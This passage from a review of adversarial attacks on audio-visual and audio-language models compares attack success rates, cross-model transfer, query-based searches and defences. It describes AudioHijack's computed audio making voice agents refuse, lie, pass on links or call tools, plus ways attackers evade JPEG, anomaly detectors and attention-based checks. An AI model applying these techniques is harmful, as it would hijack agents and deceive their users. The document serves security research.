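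There is much less evidence on the two Qwen models. The January version gives their success rates only for the output objective, 5.1% on Qwen2.5-Omni and 4.4% on Qwen3-Omni. That objective had also done badly on VideoLLaMA2 before longer training, so the low rates don't prove that the Qwen models are robust. But the encoder objective also had less effect on them than on VideoLLaMA2. It lowered the similarity between perturbed and original vectors to 0.74 on Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.93 on Qwen3-Omni, compared with 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2.

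### Wrong answers and chosen answers

Untargeted and targeted success rates can't be compared directly, because chance contributes much more to the untargeted rate. On a question with four options, a model that guessed would be wrong 75% of the time but would pick any particular wrong option only 25% of the time. If an attack made 96% of answers wrong and spread them evenly over the three wrong options, an attacker who wanted one of those options would get it 32% of the time. The difference is even greater when the target is an exact phrase, as in Ziv and colleagues' attack.

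Some of the changes may also be instability rather than damage. On Music-AVQA, the encoder objective made 12.9% of the right answers wrong, or about 10 questions in every 100, but accuracy fell by only six points. Roughly four questions in 100 must therefore have gone from wrong to right, and the success rate doesn't count these.

In another respect SoundBreak's task is harder than most, because one perturbation has to work on videos and questions that weren't used to compute it. There is no simple way to convert its rates into rates for targeted attacks.

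### How far sound can override the picture

Many AVQA questions require both sound and picture, so a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that the sound overrode the picture. The output objective accidentally provides a control, because its noise had 14 times the energy of the original sound. VideoLLaMA2 still answered 85% of the questions correctly, so the frames and the wording of the questions are apparently enough for most of AVQA.

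The combined perturbation was quieter and left the same frames in place, but accuracy fell to 3.9%, so loudness can't explain the drop. A simple loss of information can't explain it either, because guessing on multiple-choice questions would give far higher accuracy. The perturbation must have steered the model towards wrong options or stopped it from giving a valid option at all, and both would count as success under Hussain and colleagues' measure.

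Judging by their attention figures, the model used the sound more without ignoring the picture. Under the combined attack, average attention to the sound rose from 9.0 to 29.2, while attention to the video fell only from 15.5 to 13.3. An attack can succeed without such a large shift, since the encoder objective raised attention to the sound only to 13.6 and still made 89% of the right answers wrong. Low confidence would be a poor warning sign, because the model's confidence in its wrong answers under the combined attack averaged 0.85, compared with 0.93 for the same questions before the attack.

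A cleaner test would use only questions about what is visible. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) ran such a test in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, using audible speech instead of a computed perturbation. A synthetic voice repeated a false statement about the object in the video, such as calling a cat a horse. This attack is targeted and needs no access to the model's weights.

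On visual questions from MMA-Bench, which has 49 possible labels, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the false label spoken in the audio 24% of the time. Its accuracy fell by only 13 points, from 77% to 64%, so about half of those answers probably replaced ones that were already wrong. The speech affected stronger models much less. Qwen3-Omni gave the false label 5% of the time, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 0.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.2%.

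The same models were far easier to mislead on WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions that draw on both sound and picture. In this test, the voice announced one of the wrong options as the answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash chose that option 43% of the time, compared with 10% without the voice, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 10% to 32%. The models may have treated the voice as a hint about how to answer rather than as evidence about the scene. Random noise and unrelated speech, the kind of control that SoundBreak lacks, had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-Omni or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

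Unlike SoundBreak, this study also tested whether people noticed the attack. Plain speech lost most of its effect when it was quiet enough that people usually missed it. Sixteen participants rated videos with the voice at different volumes. At the lowest volume above zero, they failed to notice it in 77% of ratings, and Qwen2.5-Omni chose the attacker's option on WorldSense 21.9% of the time, up from 18.3% with the voice muted. At the loudest volume, they always noticed it, and the model chose the attacker's option 54.7% of the time.

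### Speech against on-screen text

Chen and Ghadiyaram also showed the misleading words as on-screen text instead of playing them as speech, keeping the same false answer for each question. This comes closest to comparing the two channels within one model. The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's, first for speech and then for on-screen text.

| Model | MMA-Bench, questions about the picture | MMA-Bench, questions about the sound | WorldSense |
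|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 24% / 50% | 35% / 46% | 61% / 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.4% / 5.8% | 6.2% / 10.2% | 48% / 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.8% / 2.6% | 6.7% / 12.2% | 43% / 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.2% / 1.5% | 1.7% / 2.6% | 32% / 41% |

On-screen text did better than the voice in all 12 comparisons, even when the question was about the sound. Some of the gaps are tiny, and Chen and Ghadiyaram didn't make the text and the voice equally noticeable. Changing the size of the lettering might have changed the result, as changing the volume of the voice did.

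When the voice and the text named different false answers, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the text's answer more often than the voice's, 58% to 21% on questions about the picture and 27% to 21% on questions about the sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the voice's answer slightly more often on questions about the sound, 5.5% to 3.7%. When the voice and the text named the same false answer, they reinforced each other on Qwen2.5-Omni, which gave that answer 83% of the time on both kinds of question.

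Printed and spoken words test how a model reads and listens, which may have little to do with its resistance to computed perturbations. No known study from 2025 or 2026 perturbs sound and picture separately in the same audio-visual language model, with a stated budget for each. *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs* (2025) used PGD and the fast gradient sign method to perturb only the picture in such models, because the audio-processing programs did not let gradients pass through. Hussain and colleagues avoided this problem on VideoLLaMA2.

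Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, define separate perturbation limits for sound and video, but their attacks perturb both at once. They worked with small classifiers that recognise actions in ten-second videos. In a preliminary test without any attack, they blanked out up to 30% of either the sound or the video. Losing video hurt accuracy more, by a margin of 12.3%.

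That result measures how much a classifier relies on each channel, which can differ greatly from how much harm an attacker can do through that channel. On AVQA, VideoLLaMA2 performed fairly well when loud noise masked most of the sound, but not under the quieter noise of the combined attack.

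## Unknown models, playback and defences

Nearly all the success rates so far are for attackers who had the model's weights and fed the perturbed input straight into it. A real attacker may not know which model will process a clip, and the clip may pass through a loudspeaker, a file converter or a protective filter on the way. Researchers have measured most of these obstacles on images, which makes much of the evidence about sound indirect.

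### Perturbations made on another model

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer on photographs, using 300 updates and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table lists the target models across the top and shows how often each one output the attacker's label.

| Perturbation computed on | ImageBind | OpenCLIP transformer | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
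| OpenCLIP transformer | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP convolutional network | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP models | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Perturbations made on one model transferred to the other model in its family but almost never to the other family. For the last row, Zhang and colleagues minimised the average of the two OpenCLIP models' losses, alternating between the models at each update. A single perturbation then worked on all four encoders. Because the attacker had the weights of both OpenCLIP models, only the figures for ImageBind and AudioCLIP measure transfer.

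Even those two figures overstate how well the attack transfers. ImageBind's image encoder is a frozen copy of one of OpenCLIP's. If Zhang and colleagues used the same version, the 100% between the two models measures transfer from an encoder to itself. The AudioCLIP figures come from a partly trained copy that its developers provided for compatibility with CLIP, and perturbations did not transfer to the fully trained AudioCLIP. The table is therefore good evidence of transfer between closely related models, but not of transfer to an unknown model.

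The black-box test of CrossFire has a similar weakness. Dou and colleagues perturbed photographs using ImageBind, then passed them to generators through OpenCLIP's encoder. At 16/255, 92% of the generated pictures showed a tiger and 81% of the texts mentioned one, compared with 98% and 87% when the encoders matched. Both rates fell by only six points, as one would expect if the "unknown" encoder was nearly the same as the known one.

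Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found a very different pattern. They also used photographs and the same four kinds of encoder, but with a smaller budget of 8/255. The direct attack reached the target class in 25% to 35% of attempts for every pairing, and their proxy attack, which aims at many wordings at once, did so in 31% to 44%. Encoder family made no visible difference: transfer from the OpenCLIP transformer to ImageBind was 30% instead of 100%, while transfer from AudioCLIP to that transformer was 25% instead of 0%. The smaller budget could explain the fall but not the rise. If the list of possible answers was short, more attempts would succeed by chance, and the results include no unperturbed photographs to rule this out.

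None of these tests used sound. Attacks on sound may transfer less well between ImageBind and AudioCLIP because their sound encoders, unlike their image encoders, don't descend from similar CLIP models. ImageBind's sound encoder reads a spectrogram and AudioCLIP's reads a waveform, so a perturbation made on ImageBind's spectrogram would first have to be turned into a playable clip. Attacking both encoders at once through the waveform might overcome these differences, as joint attacks did for photographs.

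Hussain and colleagues tested transfer in audio by running the perturbations from SoundBreak on models they weren't made for. They describe transfer between models and between encoders as limited, even though their attack only needed to cause an error. The exception was Whisper, the speech recogniser, on which the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time under severe distortion. But success on Whisper depended mainly on the size of the perturbation, so this is closer to drowning out speech with noise than to transfer. Random noise of the same energy might have worked as well.

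### Searching through a model's outputs

To improve perturbations by querying a closed model, Zhang and colleagues used the Square attack, which makes random changes to patches of an image and keeps those that raise a score. Their score rewards closeness to the target label and penalises closeness to the others:

score = cos( input, target ) − log Σ exp( cos( input, other label ) )

The paper's formula has the opposite sign before the logarithm, which would reward closeness to the wrong labels. This contradicts the description beside it, so the sign is probably a misprint.

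The search reached the target label for 98% of photographs on ImageBind and all of them on AudioCLIP, with up to 100,000 queries per photograph and a perturbation budget of 16/255. It needed about 19,000 queries on average for ImageBind and 4,100 for AudioCLIP. It succeeded for 30% on Titan, a commercial embedding model from Amazon whose design is secret. Starting the search from perturbations made on the OpenCLIP models raised this to 42%, although only 3% of those perturbations had worked on Titan before the search.

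The Titan test used only 50 photographs, so the 42% success rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29% to 56%, and the improvement over 30% could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Titan may be partly based on CLIP, which would explain why a CLIP perturbation is a useful starting point. At Amazon's price of $0.00006 per query, the combined method cost about $1.08 per photograph, or $2.57 per success.

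When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of search on ImageBind, doubling the limit from 10,000 to 20,000 queries raised the direct attack's success on ImageNet labels from 33% to 60%. In MS-COCO searches whose wording the attacker didn't know, doubling the limit raised the direct attack's success only from 8% to 12%, because the attack was aimed at the wrong sentence. The proxy attack's success rose from 21% to 42%.

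Neither group tried a query attack on sound. The method does not require an image, and an attacker could change short stretches of a waveform instead of patches of pixels. An attacker can measure even a tiny improvement from the vector that an embedding service returns, but an audio-language model usually returns only text, which may stay the same through thousands of small changes to the clip. Chen and colleagues suggest future work on searches guided by the model's replies.

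### Commercial voice agents

AudioHijack provides the best evidence of an attack on commercial audio models. It adds a computed echo to a clip to control the model's reply. Chen and colleagues used open models to compute their clips, which they then sent to one voice agent hosted on Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. They did not query the agents to improve the clips.

Chen and colleagues had computed the clips on close open counterparts of two of the agents, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. For Voxtral-Small, they reused the clips made on Voxtral-Mini. The two models share an audio encoder, but Voxtral-Small has a different and much larger language model, with 24 billion parameters instead of three billion.

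| Intended behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Uses a tool without being asked | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The averages are 75%, 72% and 45% of the attempts sent. Chen and colleagues sent only attempts that had already worked on the local model, 50 for each behaviour. If about 90% of attempts work locally, as on most of the open models, 75% corresponds to about 67% of all attempts. With 50 attempts per cell, the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points either way.

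The drop in the attack's success on Voxtral-Small shows how much it depends on the language model as well as the audio encoder. The relative drop was largest for the link, where one wrong character makes the address useless. A refusal can be worded in many ways, so a perturbation that only roughly steers the new model can still produce one.

The agents' settings also favoured the attack, because Chen and colleagues used the same sampling settings and tool definitions as on the local models, though they didn't know how each agent wrote those definitions into its prompt. A user might choose a higher sampling temperature, which makes replies more random. On the open version of Voxtral-Mini, the attack still worked more than 60% of the time when Chen and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3. Success fell most for tool use, which requires precisely formatted output.

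The tools included searching the web, downloading a file and sending calendar entries by email, with harmless placeholder addresses. Chen and colleagues tested simple agents rather than complete products, which might ask for confirmation or block a suspicious download. They reported the weaknesses to Microsoft and Mistral AI and included working examples.

These results are hard to compare with the 42% on Titan. The attack on Titan needed about 18,000 queries per photograph and controlled only a label, but the attacker did not need a known related model. AudioHijack controlled whole sentences without trial queries, but the attacker had a closely related model to work on for each agent. Chen and colleagues concede that transfer between model families is still inadequate. The Titan result is also not the limit for image attacks, since Hussain and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which images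 jailbroke commercial systems at high rates.

### Loudspeakers, rooms and file formats

A perturbation is a precise pattern of numbers, and playing it aloud changes the pattern in ways that people hardly notice. Loudspeakers and microphones strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, the room adds echoes, and other sounds mix in. If h describes the echoes and n the background noise, the model receives

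h ∗ (x + δ) + n

where ∗ mixes each sample with weaker copies of earlier ones. Suppose the room adds one echo at half strength, one sample late. At 16,000 samples a second, this corresponds to a detour of about two centimetres. A perturbation that alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 shrinks to half its size, because each echo partly cancels the next sample. One that stays at +0.01 for many samples grows to +0.015. Real rooms do this with thousands of echoes at once, and the attacker's computation allowed for none of them.

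This is one reason why Carlini and Wagner's perturbations failed once someone played and re-recorded them. The usual remedy is to simulate many kinds of playback, T, during the attack and minimise the average loss:

average over T of L( T(x + δ) )

The attacker then finds a pattern that works in most rooms, though the perturbation usually has to be louder. Qin and colleagues used simulated rooms this way to attack a speech recogniser. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier physical attacks on commercial speech recognition devices and wake-word detectors, so playback does not in principle prevent an attack.

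There are few measurements of how well attacks on audio-language models survive playback through the air. Hussain and colleagues cite Sadasivan and colleagues' attack on Qwen2-Audio as evidence that such perturbations can survive noise and echoes when played this way. Chen and colleagues sent audio files directly to the models and left real devices to future work. A room would add its own echo to AudioHijack's artificial one. The attack might tolerate this better than one that adds ordinary noise, since the two echoes combine into another echo. But it relies on a different computed echo for every fifth of a second, and a long natural echo would blur these together.

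Chen and colleagues tested AudioHijack against WaveGuard, a defence made for speech recognisers, and their results offer a clue about how file processing affects adversarial clips. WaveGuard distorts a clip by resampling it, filtering it, storing it with fewer amplitude levels or rebuilding it from a simple model of speech, then checks how much the output changes. The output should change more for adversarial clips than for ordinary ones, but for AudioHijack the difference was small. The area under the curve (AUC) was below 0.6 with every distortion. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial clip as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5.

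Chen and colleagues suggest that the distortions don't remove the artificial echo. If so, the attack should also survive ordinary resampling. But they also suggest that their measure of change is unstable. They could have shown which explanation is right by reporting how often the attack still worked after each distortion.

Perturbations that rely on auditory masking are probably more fragile. Chen and colleagues left them out of their comparison because earlier research had found that simple filters remove them. MP3 compression should remove them too, since it discards the masked detail where these attacks put their noise. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a perturbation that people can't hear and one that survives a change of format.

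For photographs, the corresponding obstacles are printing, re-photographing and changes to the file. By 2017, attacks on image classifiers had worked on images captured by a camera, but the studies of shared embedding spaces tested only digital changes. Dou and colleagues tested CrossFire's photographs at double and half their original size, and rotated by random angles. Success on generated pictures stayed at 97% after each change, one percentage point below the rate for unchanged CrossFire photographs. The result for rotation is surprising because the attack took no account of it.

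### Compression and denoising

A defender can deliberately use the same kinds of processing to destroy a perturbation before the input reaches the encoder. The table compares such defences, with perturbation budgets of 16/255 for photographs and 0.05 for sounds. The last column shows results for attackers who knew about the defence and accounted for it.

| Defence and attack | Input | No defence | With defence | Attacker allowed for it |
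|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, direct attack on ImageBind's labels | Photographs | 100% | 5% | 88% |
| JPEG, direct attack on AudioCLIP's labels | Photographs | 100% | 27% | 94% |
| JPEG, CrossFire on generated pictures | Photographs | 98% | 91% | not tested |
| Denoising, CrossFire on generated pictures | Photographs | 98% | 87% | not tested |
| Denoising, CrossFire on generated pictures | Sounds | 94% | 89% | not tested |

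JPEG saves space by rounding off fine detail. The rounding has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation in their attack. This restored most of the attack's success, so a defence tested only against attackers who don't know about it deserves little trust.

JPEG still weakened the attack. The compressed photographs had an average similarity of 0.40 to their targets on ImageBind, compared with 0.77 for ordinary perturbed photographs without compression. A similarity of 0.40 is enough to fool a classifier, but Akbarian and colleagues found that generated pictures first matched the target at an average similarity of 0.52. JPEG may therefore protect an application that generates pictures or text more than one that assigns labels. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the JPEG-resistant photographs on a generator.

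CrossFire's 91% under JPEG is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' results. In their tests, compressing a perturbed photograph moved its ImageBind embedding by 77 degrees, so the similarity between the embeddings before and after compression was only 0.23. CrossFire's photographs were within about 14 degrees of the generated tiger picture. If compression moved them by 77 degrees too, they would end up at least 63 degrees from that picture, with a similarity of 0.46 at most. Unaltered photographs already had a similarity of 0.42 to it, and none produced a tiger.

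Perhaps Dou and colleagues compressed their photographs less, or perhaps an embedding close to that of a natural picture is more stable than one that the attack has pushed towards a text. The second explanation would favour attackers using sound, because CrossFire also aims at a natural-sounding clip when it attacks audio. Researchers could easily test this by measuring how far MP3 compression moves the embeddings of CrossFire's clips.

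For generated text, denoising reduced CrossFire's success rate from 86% to 81% on sound and from 87% to 75% on photographs. The two defences used different diffusion models, which learn to turn noisy inputs into clean ones, so these figures don't establish whether perturbations are harder to remove from sound or from photographs. CrossFire wasn't designed to evade either defence, and an attack that was would probably succeed at least as often, so these denoisers offer little protection.

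Stronger purification can work better. Akbarian and colleagues' method, which rebuilds each photograph and votes over the versions, almost entirely stopped the direct attack, but the attacked photographs were made before the defence existed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to a photograph and has a diffusion model remove both the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. They adapted their attacks to DiffPure by approximating its gradient and averaging over its random choices. On LanguageBind, the direct attack reached about 10% in both classification and searches, while the proxy attack reached 68% in classification and 72% in searches. They did not run this test on sound.

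### Detecting unusual embeddings

A defender can also reject an input instead of repairing it. Zhang and colleagues compared the embedding of each photograph with those of slightly altered copies, since a little blurring or cropping should not change the meaning of an ordinary photograph. On ImageBind, the average similarity between original and copies was 0.88 for ordinary photographs and 0.37 for perturbed ones. It was 0.78 for the JPEG-resistant photographs, and they conclude that these defeat the detector because their range of similarities overlaps with that of ordinary photographs.

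The reported figures suggest that JPEG-resistant images only partly defeat this defence. When the altered copy was a JPEG, ordinary photographs averaged 0.88 (standard deviation 0.04) and JPEG-resistant ones averaged 0.73 (standard deviation 0.08). If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.80 would wrongly flag about 2.5% of ordinary photographs and catch about 80% of the JPEG-resistant ones. On AudioCLIP, mirroring the photographs separated the two groups even better. However, the attacker had prepared only for JPEG and could also prepare for blurring and mirroring. A version for sound might compare a clip with copies at slightly different speeds or volumes, but nobody has tried this on ImageBind or AudioCLIP.

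Another kind of detector compares an input's embedding with those of ordinary inputs of the same type. One version measures the distance to the nearest ordinary examples and rejects inputs that are too far from them. This worked on sound when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested it against attacks on XmediaNet's labels. They counted an attempt as a success only if it escaped detection and produced the target label. The direct attack's success rate fell from 100% to 21% on sounds, and from 99.6% to 18% on photographs with ImageBind.

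They then gave the attacker a way round it, by adding a second term to the proxy attack's loss:

L(δ) = 1 − average similarity to the sample texts + α × average distance to ordinary inputs

The number α sets how much the attacker values staying hidden. With α = 1, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on sounds and 93% on photographs, so the detector hardly protects against an attacker who expects it. The detector helped more in searches, where the attacker doesn't know the user's words and the possible targets are more scattered. There, it cut the proxy attack's success rate on sounds from 65% to 48%.

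These tests used standard detectors that the defender had not tuned to the new attack. On LanguageBind, photographs made for searches still ranked on average within the most suspicious 3% to 9%, depending on the detector. A defender who could reject or double-check a tenth of all uploads would catch many of them. Photographs made for classification ranked between 22% and 71%, too low in suspicion for that approach to work.

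### Warnings, self-checks and attention

Operators of audio-language models have further defences because they control the prompt and can examine the reply. Chen and colleagues tested several of these, mostly on Voxtral-Mini, one of the smaller models they attacked.

One defence was a warning in the prompt that explained the attack and gave an ordinary and a hijacked exchange as examples. It lowered the attack's success by less than seven points for every behaviour except refusals and links. The clips had been computed without the warning, so it mostly failed even against an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who knew could also have included the warning among the requests used to compute the perturbation.

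A second defence was to ask the model whether its own reply reflected the user's request or an injected instruction. This caught only 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary replies. It missed nearly all cases in which the model said it heard nothing or refused to help, since a model might give these replies for innocent reasons. A false caption would probably also escape, because "Rain is falling" is a normal answer to a request to describe a clip, and a model that can no longer detect the barking has nothing to check the caption against.

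Hiding part of the audio from the model worked somewhat better. A perturbation depends on many precise details, so removing some of them should change the model's predictions more than it would for an ordinary clip. Chen and colleagues measured this change as

D = KL( p, q ) + KL( q, p )

where p and q are the model's predicted probabilities before and after they masked some audio tokens, and KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.85, and smaller masks gave better results. With the threshold set so that both kinds of mistake were equally common, the detector still got 21% to 36% of clips wrong.

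The best detector used the model's internal attention. AudioHijack works partly by drawing attention to the audio and away from the user's request, so Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the difference between attention to the audio and attention to the request. It caught 93% of the adversarial clips, and 98% of the clips it flagged were adversarial. This is the only defence in the paper that was tested against an attacker who knew about it. That attacker settled for a smaller shift in attention, lowering the required share from 0.015 to 0.010. Detection fell to 69% and precision to 90%, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than ten points. A more determined attacker could include the detector's score in the loss, which might reduce detection further.

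Precision would also be much lower in practice, because most clips are harmless. If half of the test clips were adversarial, the figures for the unaware attacker imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 1.9% of ordinary clips. On a service where one clip in 1,000 is adversarial, only about one flagged clip in 21 would be a real attack, or about one in 110 against the aware attacker. The detector might still help decide when to ask the user to confirm before sending an email or downloading a file.

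### Retraining the encoder

A more fundamental approach is adversarial training, in which developers perturb the training examples and teach the model to answer correctly anyway. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used TeCoA, an existing method, to retrain a version of CLIP on perturbed photographs, and then ran their attacks on the retrained model. The table shows how well the proxy attack worked.

| Budget | ImageNet labels | MS-COCO searches |
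|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 14% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 52% | 24% |
| 32/255 | 74% | 64% |

At 8/255, the same attack had succeeded on 94% of labels and 71% of searches on ImageBind without this training. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the training seems to force attackers to use a larger perturbation rather than remove the weakness. In photographs, a perturbation of 32/255 may be visible. In sound, a larger perturbation might hinder an attacker less when the carrier is loud or nobody listens to the clip.

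Zhang and colleagues expect adversarial training to harm shared embedding spaces more than ordinary classifiers, because paired data are scarcer and some inputs, such as sound and text in ImageBind, were never paired. They also doubt that robustness guarantees can help. Existing methods can prove that no perturbation within a given budget will change a classifier's answer, but a shared embedding has to serve tasks that its developers don't know in advance.

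Some work since then has covered sound. Lu's RLBind is a method for hardening LanguageBind, and *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* proposes one for encoders such as ImageBind. Both papers measure how often the model still gives the right label for a perturbed input. A targeted attack would be needed to find out whether an attacker can choose which wrong label a hardened sound encoder gives.
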